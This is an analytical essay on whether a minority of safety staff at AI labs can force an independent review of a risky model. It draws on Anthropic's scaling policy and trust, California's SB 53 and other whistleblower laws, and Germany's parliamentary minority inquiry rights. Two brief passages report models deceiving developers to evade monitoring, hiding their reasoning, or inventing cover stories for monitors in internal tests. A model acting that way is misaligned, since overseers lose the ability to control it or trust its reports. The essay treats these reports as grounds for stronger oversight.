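A single employee can start an investigation at Anthropic. The scaling policy lets staff report possible breaches, anonymously if they wish, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. The company promises to investigate promptly, document its findings and protect the employee who reported from retaliation. If the complaint concerns the officer, staff can take it to a member of the board. The board receives a summary of all reports each quarter, and is told promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk.

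This threshold is lower than the five employees out of twenty in the earlier example, but the investigation covers only whether Anthropic broke its own policy. If the staff followed every step and the model is still dangerous, there is no breach to find. An employee might get around this by arguing that skipping an obvious test breaks the policy's commitment to "put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk. Even then, management would investigate itself with no fixed deadline, and the release would not have to wait.

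The policy also rules out contracts that would stop departing employees from raising safety concerns in public. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that Anthropic's earlier severance agreements contained concealed gag clauses, which the company dropped only after the public had criticised OpenAI for a similar practice.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a single employee, could in some cases force an outside review that the chief executive doesn't want. Anthropic must get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out so much that outsiders can't judge the conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each declare that too much is missing. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it can automate or dramatically speed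 up AI research, so the company controls whether the first condition is met.

Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. It can do this without waiting for a breach or showing that the report leaves too much out. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly everything the company knows about the risks. This resembles a minority inquiry right, but it belongs to the trust as a whole, so a lone trustee would need colleagues' support. A worried tester would depend on a written objection reaching the trustees and enough of them taking it up. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report, but the chief executive can release the model in the meantime.

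Two trustees could perhaps block a decision when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. The trust had four members and one vacancy when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, and it appoints new trustees by majority vote. If it approves Risk Reports by the same rule, a two-to-two split would block approval. The two dissenters would then have a veto, but not a right to a review. They might soon lose that veto, because trustees serve one-year terms and their colleagues could decline to renew them.

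The scaling policy gives a single director no special power. Delaware directors have a right to inspect company records, which is more useful to an Anthropic director than to Zico Kolter at OpenAI because the Anthropic director sits on the board of the company that holds the test results. But a director who wanted a delay would need a majority of the board.

The rights of staff and trustees under the policy are also easy to change. The chief executive and the officer propose amendments, and the board must consult the trust before approving them but doesn't need its consent. Anthropic amended the current version four times between April and July 2026. One of those amendments gave the trust its power to demand reviews, which a future amendment could remove.

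### The price of a shareholder lawsuit

Outside shareholders can sue to enforce the trust agreement, but Sharma explains that an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power continuously for a year before suing and must keep it until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own. The company, the founders' holding company and the voting trustees can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold.

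The cost of 10% of the voting shares can be estimated from the listing. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into a fund for public benefit, which Lichtenberg gives as about 5% of the company. The total is therefore about 16.9 billion shares, worth $1.4 trillion at $83 each. The fund's shares have no votes, and neither do Amazon's (14.6% of the company) or Google's (13.4%). Excluding these three holdings leaves about 11.3 billion shares, a tenth of which would cost about $94 billion. The 5% is rounded, so the real cost could be between $85 billion and $105 billion. It would be lower if other business partners also hold many non-voting shares.

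So a group of investors would need about as many shares as Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold in the public offering. Anyone who first bought at the listing would have to wait until November 2027 to sue. Amazon and Google have the money, but their shares don't count because they carry no votes. A minority of the founders would also fall short. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so three dissenting founders would have little more than 6% of the votes that count.

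A successful lawsuit would enforce the terms of the trust, which is different from making Anthropic examine a model. Sharma notes that shareholders have other legal remedies, but the threshold makes this one unrealistic for nearly all of them. Dutch law lets shareholders with much smaller stakes ask a court to order an inquiry into the company itself.

### Whether the trustees know enough about AI safety

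Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support this. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Stubbs at least is used to judging technical evidence, but none of the four built a career on testing AI models for danger.

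The membership also changes quickly. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined in January, according to Anthropic (2026), but wasn't among the four trustees in October. A trustee who stays for less than a year has little time to learn which test results to question.

Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in many areas, and gives Bernanke's knowledge of economic disruption as a reason for his appointment. Trustees receive no shares or profits, so they don't gain financially when a model sells well. In explaining the original design, Anthropic said it wanted directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance stockholders' interests against the public's at critical moments. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance,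 similarly says that the founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and wanted a company structure that took this into account.

This is a reasonable way to choose people who will appoint directors. It works less well for deciding whether a Risk Report needs an outside review, because the trustees must first notice that something is wrong with the report. Their regular company briefings come from management, and the scaling policy doesn't list the trust among the recipients of staff complaints about breaches. Adding the trust to that list would be easy and would give the trustees a source of expertise that management doesn't control.

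Other critics think such bodies have too much power. Jesse Fried, a professor of corporate law at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's was hard to remove and could do as it liked, however much that damaged the parent company, Unilever. Fortune compares this with OpenAI before its restructuring. The objection has some force against a trust that can replace most of a board, but much less against a right to an investigation, because a mistaken demand takes some of the owners' time and money but leaves the decision with the people who normally make it.

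### Who can pause, who pays and what follows a bypass

Sharma, who works on international AI standards, proposes three tests for a company that says it would delay a product for safety. The company should state who has the authority to pause, set aside enough money to sustain the delay, and specify the consequences for managers who bypass the rules.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can pause a release, and so can the board. Sharma also wants a company to specify what evidence triggers a pause and what must change before work resumes. Anthropic has done this only in part, mainly for when it is clearly ahead of its competitors. Otherwise, its policy only confirms that it can pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which Anthropic made explicit in April. Sharma would also require anyone who overrides a pause to record the reasons before the release. Anthropic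 publishes its reasons for accepting a risk, but not every release comes with a Risk Report, so some of those reasons may appear after the model is in use.

Anthropic could afford a delay. Sharma suggests that the finance chief work out the effect of waiting 90 days. Mowshowitz puts revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Delaying one model would leave the older ones on sale, but even losing all revenue for three months would equal about a seventh of the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from the listing. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year after September. If the payments are spread evenly, the proceeds would also cover the roughly $17 billion due over 90 days.

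The pressure to release comes from longer-term commitments. Anthropic has about $900 billion of them, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and will need rapidly growing sales to meet them. Before the listing, Google could also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Zinner reports that after Google bought shares alongside the listing, only $10 billion of its promised financing remained for Anthropic to draw, subject to conditions. He cautions that such contractual rights don't show that a supplier has used them to press Anthropic. Still, managers might release a model because they expect to lose funding otherwise, even if nobody threatens them.

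Anthropic's rules are vaguest about what happens after someone bypasses them. If an investigation confirms a breach, the company promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action", and it may tell the public if the safety risk is material. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The policy sets no penalty for a chief executive who releases a model without a required approval, and it gives no outsider the power to stop the release.

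The trust's four directors would have enough votes on the board to dismiss the chief executive if they all agreed. But the staff might force a reversal, as OpenAI's did. Anthropic's founders would also have a majority of the general shareholder vote, and if Mowshowitz is right, they and the employees could then overrule the trust that appointed those directors.

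## California's reporting law and what safety staff can do today

California's Senate Bill 53 (CalMatters, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects safety staff who report a serious danger and requires the largest labs to run an anonymous channel for such reports. OpenAI and Anthropic can't rewrite this law, whereas both can rewrite their own safety policies without the consent of the staff who rely on them. But the law gives staff no right to an investigation of a set scope, and a lab doesn't have to delay a release while it looks into their complaint.

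### Whom the law protects, and for which warnings

The main protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI legislation). Such incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

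It is unclear how many people this definition covers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would include only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide between them. The law does not protect employees of outside evaluators, directors who aren't also employees, or contractors, whom labs often hire to attack models in tests.

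The covered staff may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping control. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Staff may also report breaches of the law's transparency rules, and an older California statute protects any employee who does so.

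The five testers' suspicion that a model could help someone build a biological weapon fits this definition well. The Institute points out that a risk of 49 deaths does not meet it, and that hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents may not either. A cyberattack of any size is outside the definition if a human directed the model to carry it out.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how much the limits can matter. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that in January the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with her objections and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Concerns like hers probably don't amount to a catastrophic risk, so she would have needed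 to show she was reporting a breach of the law.

### What happens to a report

Staff can take a warning to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency.

The law requires developers to provide the anonymous channel if they have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. They must send anyone who makes a report a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must also share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This is an improvement because a manager who dislikes a tester's warning can no longer lawfully keep it from the board indefinitely.

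The law's timing is much less helpful. If the five testers use the channel on Friday and the model ships on Monday, their first update could arrive four weeks after the release, and the directors might not read the complaint for three months. The law also doesn't specify who investigates, what question they must answer, which records they must examine or when they must finish. Management could choose a narrow question, or report every month that the investigation was still open, and a violation would be hard to prove.

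Going to the state may not help either. The Institute writes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law. The Office of Emergency Services receives companies' reports of safety incidents but lacks clear powers to make the companies change their behaviour.

Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small team, because the details of a test can reveal who ran it, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who made the report. Good faith is enough to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee who reports in good faith but on thin evidence may therefore have no remedy under the new law if the company identifies them and retaliates.

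### What a lab pays for breaking the rules

The law gives employees the most protection after retaliation has happened. The employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. While the case is pending, a court can issue a temporary order, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other staff from speaking up. Such an order could keep a tester in the job, but the law doesn't provide a similar way to delay the model's release.

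The fines are small. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, slightly less than the median Anthropic engineer earns in a week, according to self-reported pay data in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026). A successful lawsuit could cost the company far more, since about half of that engineer's pay is in shares. Other violations, such as misleading the public about catastrophic risks, carry a maximum fine of $1 million each, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, while employees can sue over retaliation themselves, as the National Law Review notes.

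A lab could use one of those other violations to bind itself. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek a fine if they don't follow it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is one example. If a lab wrote a minority inquiry right into its framework, ignoring a valid demand would probably break state law, and staff could report the breach with legal protection. The lab could still delete the right, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Enforcement would be rather weak, because the attorney general could seek a modest fine but has no evident power under this law to order the review.

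It is too early to judge how well the reporting system works. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual report on the warnings received from staff.

### New York, Illinois, Congress and the European Union

Illinois adopted much of the Californian model in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* requires the same anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. It leaves out California's special rules for retaliation lawsuits, so a dismissed tester would have to rely on Illinois's general Whistleblower Act. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law takes effect in January 2027, and from 2028 large labs must also hire an independent auditor every year. An auditor who checks whether the lab followed its framework might well find a skipped test, but the law gives staff no power to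 demand an audit before a release.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) also takes effect in January 2027. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Earlier drafts protected whistleblowers, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version does not. The text from the New York State Senate requires labs to report critical incidents within 72 hours and creates no internal channel for staff. New York's general whistleblower law partly fills these gaps. The Institute for Law & AI describes it as covering significant danger to even one person, so a tester in New York may be able to report more than a tester in California.

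The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff in every state. It would make restrictive confidentiality agreements unenforceable, let employees take retaliation claims to federal court instead of private arbitration, and award double back pay. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to broaden the proposals it was considering. The following month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

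The European Union comes closest to guaranteeing an answer to staff who report a concern. Its whistleblowing directive requires the recipient of a report to acknowledge it within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. The directive's protections were due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, and the EU's AI Office already runs a dedicated reporting channel. But the directive doesn't suspend a release while the person who made the report waits for feedback.

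Ganz and Koch want deadlines of this kind in American law because they think the main deterrent to whistleblowing is the expectation that nothing will happen. They also want independent fact finders to oversee investigations and hear from the whistleblower. These changes would fill two of the gaps in California's law, but they still wouldn't require a lab to delay a launch.

### The "right to warn" letter

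Some of these laws go back to a dispute over the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes how Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and refused to promise never to criticise the company. By refusing, he risked losing shares worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. The agreements also forbade people to mention that they existed, so the public learned of them only after he spoke. More than 500 people may have signed one.

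The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024. A day later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and the company soon promised to drop the clauses. Publicity worked quickly in this case, but the dispute was over a written contract that any reader could understand. Testers who distrust a safeguard against biological weapons would find it much harder to make their case in the press, and might spread dangerous information by trying.

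In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, stop enforcing agreements that prevent it, and not retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. California's SB 53 has since made anonymous channels compulsory for large labs, but it doesn't explicitly protect warnings to the public, which the employees also wanted.

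Even if the companies had accepted all four demands, nobody would have had to investigate a warning or delay a release. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI all stayed anonymous. If staff are that reluctant to sign a general letter by name, few will openly sign a demand that delays their employer's next product. A lab that adopted a minority inquiry right might need someone outside management to count the signatures and keep the names secret.

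### Google DeepMind's union campaign and the other labs

Employees at Google DeepMind have organised mainly over military uses of AI. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them signed a letter asking the lab's leaders to end military access to its technology and create a governance body to prevent such use. About 300 London staff sought to join the Communication Workers Union in 2025, after Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. The campaign's demands in 2026 reportedly included an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

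An ethics body could offer something close to a minority inquiry right if a fixed number of employees could make it open a case. A right to refuse work may not stop the work, because the company can give the task to somebody else. In Sweden, by contrast, a workplace safety representative can stop dangerous work for everyone until an inspector decides.

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta or xAI has a rule that lets a minority compel a review. AIWI compares whistleblowing policies, which don't necessarily include such a rule, and in January 2026 OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its policy in full. AIWI also cites scores out of ten for whether companies make clear that confidentiality agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. Anthropic received ten, OpenAI and Google seven each, and Meta and xAI zero. The list doesn't include Microsoft.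 A company that doesn't publish its whistleblowing policy is unlikely to have published the stronger right to force a review, though it could have unpublished internal procedures.

### What staff feared in late 2026

In September 2026 a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could threaten human existence, and the announcement went viral. Dario Amodei then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so. The resignation may have helped bring this about, but Lau and colleagues report only the order of events. Resigning is a large personal sacrifice to make for a hearing, and it leaves the lab with one fewer person willing to object.

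By November many more people were worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control, and some had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

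Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff have also debated keeping future models for internal use only. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These commitments are meaningful, but they don't give a worried employee a way to make either company examine a particular model.

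Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common the fears are, and some of them may not be employees. But a minority right wouldn't require the fears to be common. If a quarter of the safety staff could force a review, ten of these sources would be enough on a staff of forty. They would need to agree that someone independent should look at a given model, but not on whether to stop training.

The right to force a review would have to cover internal use as well, or a company could avoid one by never releasing the model. California's law already covers internal use. Staff can report dangers from the development, storage or use of a model that no customer has seen. Large labs must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

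## Germany: a quarter of parliament can open an inquiry

Article 44 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, lets a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, force an inquiry into a specific question, with full access to the files. California's safety staff can report a danger, but nobody has to open such an inquiry in response. The German rule dates from 1949, and majorities have had decades to look for ways around it, so German courts have already decided several questions that a lab would face, such as when a majority may refuse a witness and whether a secrecy agreement with an outsider overrides the minority's right.

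### From a fifth to a quarter

Article 34 of the Weimar constitution of 1919 set the threshold at a fifth of the members, who could also insist on particular evidence. The best-known Weimar inquiry, however, was set up by the National Assembly rather than by a minority of its members. It began in August 1919 and examined, among other things, whether Germany had missed chances to end the First World War. On 18 November Paul von Hindenburg, the former head of the army, came to answer questions about submarine warfare. He instead read out a prepared statement, over the chairman's objections, and claimed that an English general had said the German army was "stabbed in the back". The hearing publicized this false account of the defeat nationwide, and nationalists used it against the republic for years.

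When politicians drafted the Basic Law after the Second World War, they raised the threshold from a fifth to a quarter. Röben reports that they did this because radical parties had abused inquiries under Weimar. But the higher threshold would have been weak protection, because a threshold only keeps out small groups. In the Reichstag elected in September 1930, the Nazis had 107 of 577 seats, too few for even a fifth. With the 41 members of the German National People's Party they had 148, three more than the 145 needed for a quarter. After the July 1932 election, the Nazis had 230 of 608 seats and could have met either threshold alone.

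The drafters also left out the minority's right to demand evidence. According to Röben, the surviving records don't explain why, though the drafters agreed that the minority on a committee needed protection. A lawsuit in 2002 settled what the omission meant. A lab could avoid that dispute by writing evidence rights into its rule from the start.

### From the motion to the report

For half a century, inquiries followed Article 44, the rules of criminal procedure, and draft rules from a cross-party working group. The Bundestag passed a dedicated statute, the Committees of Inquiry Act, in 2001.

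An inquiry under the act begins with a motion that defines the question. If a quarter of the members support it, the Bundestag must set up the committee without delay and may not change the question unless the applicants agree. In an older case from the state of Schleswig-Holstein, the majority had added topics to an opposition inquiry, and the Federal Constitutional Court protected the minority against additions that would slow the inquiry down or divert it. A lab's management could do the same to a safety review. If five testers doubted one safeguard against biological weapons, management could ask the reviewer to check forty other safeguards by the same deadline.

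If the majority thinks part of the question is unconstitutional, the act requires the Bundestag to open the inquiry into the rest. The applicants can ask the Constitutional Court to restore the excluded part.

The parliamentary groups fill the committee's seats in proportion to their strength, and every group gets at least one. The parties that support the government therefore normally have a majority on the committee, even when the opposition forced the inquiry. They control the timetable, but a quarter of the committee's members can demand a file or a witness, and the committee must comply unless the evidence is inadmissible or impossible to get. On a committee of fifteen, this takes four members. The committee can fine witnesses who don't appear, and a judge can order up to six months' detention for a witness who refuses to testify without a legal excuse.

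If the majority on the committee rejects a demand for evidence, a quarter of the committee's members can take the dispute to the Federal Court of Justice. If the government withholds files, it must give its reasons in writing, and the Constitutional Court decides whether those reasons are good enough.

At the end, the committee sends the Bundestag a written report, which includes the findings of any members who disagree. Article 44 bars courts from reviewing the report but leaves them free to reach a different view of the facts. The government does not have to suspend the disputed policy while the inquiry runs.

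The dissenting report is probably the easiest part to copy. It requires almost no resources, and it would let a lab's directors read the five testers' interpretation of the evidence next to the reviewer's.

### The party donations ruling of 2002

The lawsuit over evidence came from an inquiry the opposition had not asked for. In 1999 the Social Democrats (SPD) and the Greens, who had replaced Helmut Kohl's government a year earlier, set up a committee on secret donations to his party, the Christian Democrats (CDU). The Bundestag later widened the inquiry to irregular finances in any party. The CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, then wanted the committee to examine the SPD's property and publishing interests and to question the SPD chancellor, Gerhard Schröder. The majority refused much of this, saying it fell outside the committee's task.

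The CDU/CSU sued and partly won. The minority's protection lasts throughout an inquiry, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary, *CDU/CSU parliamentary group partially successful* (2002). The majority must accept the minority's demands for evidence unless they are unreasonable or clearly abusive, for example because they fall outside the inquiry's question or serve only to cause delay. A majority that refuses must give reasons. The Court checks whether those reasons are comprehensible and reasonable, but it doesn't decide which witnesses the committee needs.

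By this standard, the majority had violated the minority's rights on four issues concerning the SPD's assets. It had also failed to justify dropping the finance minister, Hans Eichel, as a witness after agreeing to call him. But Schröder didn't have to appear, because the motion to question him had procedural defects. The majority could also decline to call two officials whom the committee had already interviewed informally.

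The Court gave the minority these rights even though the majority had started the inquiry. Otherwise the opposition would have had to open a second committee on the same subject, and witnesses would have testified twice. The same rule would close a loophole that a lab might overlook. A chief executive who expected the safety staff to demand a review could order one first, choose a friendly investigator and then tell the staff that the matter was already being investigated. The executive would gain little by doing this if the minority kept its evidence rights in management's own review.

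Röben notes that the Court ruled for the minority within six months, but its judgment of 8 April left the committee just over nine weeks before its final report of 13 June. The judges didn't order the committee to hear the missing evidence, and let it set its own priorities as long as it respected the minority's rights. They warned future majorities against scheduling the minority's witnesses so late that they drop out when time runs short. If there isn't time for everyone's evidence, both sides have to give something up. A two-week review at a lab would need such a scheduling rule even more, because postponing an interview by a few days could mean it never takes place.

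### The secret selector lists

The minority had much less success when it wanted secret files that belonged partly to another country. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had searched internet traffic for the US National Security Agency (NSA), using search criteria, known as selectors, that the NSA supplied. In March 2014 the Bundestag set up a committee of inquiry into the NSA's activities. The committee wanted the lists of selectors, which would show whom the Americans had targeted. The government refused because the United States had not agreed to release them. Instead, it appointed an expert to read the lists and write an opinion.

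The two opposition parties, the Left and the Greens, took the government to court in September 2015. They lost in October 2016, although the judges accepted much of their argument. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of 13 October 2016* (2016) confirm that the committee's right to evidence covered the lists in principle. The expert's opinion could not replace them, because he wasn't working for the committee. The government also could not treat parliament as an outsider that must be kept from every secret, since parliament has its own secrecy rules and shares responsibility for the country's security. A promise to a foreign state does not by itself limit the right either, because such promises rank below the constitution.

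However, the Court weighed the likely consequences of breaking the promise. The government predicted that American intelligence would cooperate less and that this would leave a gap in Germany's security. The Court reviewed this prediction only lightly. It also thought the committee could do most of its work without the names. The government had already told the committee how the two services compiled and filtered the selectors and how many the BND had rejected, as the Court explains in *In the particular case of NSA selector lists* (2016).

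The weak point in this reasoning is that the government itself had promised the secrecy. The Court held that a secrecy agreement could not limit the inquiry, but then allowed the harm from breaching one to limit it. That harm was probably real, because intelligence services rarely share material with partners who pass it on. A lab could make similar promises to government customers, chip suppliers or the companies whose systems it uses in tests. It would need to tell them beforehand that a reviewer may see the material in confidence. Most of them could accept this far more easily than the NSA could accept a parliamentary committee seeing its material. If a file has to stay closed, the minority should choose the expert who reads it, or at least agree to the choice.

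### When the opposition is smaller than a quarter

Germany's two biggest political groups, the CDU/CSU and the SPD, governed together after the 2013 election. They held 503 of 630 seats, according to DW's *No special favors for German opposition* (2016). The Left and the Greens held the other 127, which was 31 short of the quarter needed to force an inquiry (158 members). The governing majority was so large that the opposition could not use this right on its own.

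In April 2014 the Bundestag adopted the coalition's remedy, changing its rules of procedure so that 120 members could demand an inquiry. The two opposition parties, the Left and the Greens, could reach that number together with seven votes to spare, but neither could reach it alone. The change was to last only until the next election.

The Left sued for a firmer right, in the constitution or at least in statutes, and lost in May 2016. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 May 2016* (2016) recognise a general principle of effective opposition, but deny that it obliges parliament to create special rights for opposition parties. The Basic Law's framers had chosen a quarter deliberately, and the judges would not read a lower number into it. They also held that rights reserved for opposition groups would be unconstitutional, because the constitution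 gives all members of parliament equal status. The law professor Rossi points out that the lawsuit, which was meant to win such rights, led to an explicit ban on them.

When the Court ruled that it could hear the case, it explained that the right to an inquiry has value even if unused, because the government may release information to avoid an inquiry that the opposition can credibly threaten. Max Weber had expected the same effect. But the threat depends on both sides believing that the minority could carry it out. The 120-member rule was weak in this respect because the majority could change it at any time and the opposition couldn't enforce it before the Constitutional Court.

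In the selector case, two members from the Left and the Greens made up a quarter of the NSA committee, which under the 2001 act would normally let them challenge the government's refusal. The Court dismissed their application because their parties held less than a quarter of the Bundestag. The 120-member rule did not help them because it was only an internal rule of procedure. The Court still heard the case, since a parliamentary group may also sue on behalf of the Bundestag as a whole.

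A lab can amend its own safety policy, such as the one that lets Anthropic's trust demand outside reviews, so the policy is much more like the Bundestag's rules of procedure than like Article 44.

### The Bundestag elected in 2025

The Bundestag elected in February 2025 again has 630 seats and a coalition of CDU/CSU and SPD, but the coalition is much smaller, with 328 seats. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 152, the Greens 85 and the Left 64, and one member represents the Danish and Frisian minorities. Nearly half the members are in opposition, but no single opposition party can open an inquiry alone. The table compares these opposition parties with those of 2013, using the present threshold of a quarter and the Weimar threshold of a fifth.

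| Election | Members demanding an inquiry | Seats | A fifth (126) | A quarter (158) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Left and Greens | 127 | Yes | No |
| 2025 | AfD | 152 | Yes | No |
| 2025 | Greens and Left | 149 | Yes | No |
| 2025 | AfD and Left | 216 | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 | AfD and Greens | 237 | Yes | Yes |

The AfD is six members short of a quarter. The Greens and the Left together are nine short, or eight if the minority representative joins them. Either party could easily reach a quarter with the AfD, but both refuse to work with it. In the summer of 2025 the Greens and the Left called for an inquiry into the masks that Jens Spahn, now leader of the CDU/CSU group, had bought as health minister during the pandemic, but they didn't have the votes. The coalition instead set up a study commission on the pandemic, which cannot compel witnesses to testify.

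The Weimar threshold of one-fifth would narrowly have given the right to the opposition of 2013. In the present Bundestag, either that threshold or a return to the 120-member threshold would also let the AfD open inquiries alone. No numerical threshold can include the Greens and the Left, who together have 149 members, while excluding the AfD, which has 152, and the Court has ruled out giving the right to some opposition parties by name.

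A lab would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If five of twenty safety staff can force a review because they found a flaw in a test, another five can force one because they want to slow AI development in general. Raising the threshold to eight would stop both groups, so a condition like Ekeli's prima facie case would be a better safeguard. If staff had to name the test and explain what might be wrong with it, the second group would find it harder to force a review.

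### The refusal of the Warburg inquiry

In April 2023 the CDU/CSU held 197 of the Bundestag's 736 seats, more than the quarter (184) needed to demand an inquiry, but the Bundestag still refused their request. The parties wanted to investigate how Hamburg had handled tax claims against M.M. Warburg, a private bank that had taken part in cum-ex deals. In these deals, traders moved shares around the dividend date so that investors could reclaim tax that nobody had paid. In 2016 Hamburg's tax office let a claim of about €47 million lapse, shortly after the mayor, Olaf Scholz of the SPD, had met the bank's owners. Scholz, who was chancellor by 2023, denied having influenced the decision. A CDU/CSU paper printed by the Bundestag quotes his testimony that he had no "detailed, active memory" of the conversations.

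The coalition of SPD, Greens and Free Democrats objected that the Bundestag may investigate the federal government but not the internal affairs of a federal state. Hamburg's own parliament was already holding an inquiry. Constitutional lawyers took the objection seriously at a Bundestag hearing that June. Sauer, one of the experts, considered the motion largely unconstitutional and thought the Bundestag could open an inquiry into the lawful part only if the applicants agreed. Achenbach had no objection to asking whether federal ministers had informed parliament promptly and fully about the case, but she found questions about Scholz's time as mayor more doubtful.

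In July the majority rejected the whole motion. The CDU/CSU called this contrary to all parliamentary practice and sued. Shortly before the election of February 2025, it complained in a question printed by the Bundestag that the Constitutional Court had still not decided. Voters removed Scholz from office in that election, before the court ruled. A committee of inquiry ends with the parliament that set it up, so a later judgment could clarify the law but could not give the applicants their inquiry.

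The coalition may have been right about most of the motion, but its view of the law prevailed while the case was pending, whether or not it was correct. The minority had enough votes, a constitutional right to an inquiry and a court to enforce that right. Even so, for a year and a half it got no inquiry, not even into the questions that Achenbach considered lawful.

In October 2025, Hesse's constitutional court held that a minority whose motion is partly unconstitutional is still entitled to an inquiry into the lawful parts, if these preserve the essentials of what it wanted to investigate (*Leitsätze zum Urteil des Staatsgerichtshofs vom 22. Oktober 2025*, 2025). The ruling doesn't bind the Bundestag, but it is a good model for a lab. If management disputes one of the questions the five testers raised, the reviewer should start on the others that day.

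Going to court takes a long time even after an inquiry committee has been set up. In North Rhine-Westphalia, four opposition members of a committee demanded evidence in late 2024 about how the state government and its security authorities had acted. The majority rejected their motions as inadmissible, and the state's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW, ruled on the dispute about eighteen months later, on 30 June 2026. The majority rejected further motions in June 2025, and the court found in 2026 that the majority had acted unlawfully. By then, the next state election was less than a year away.

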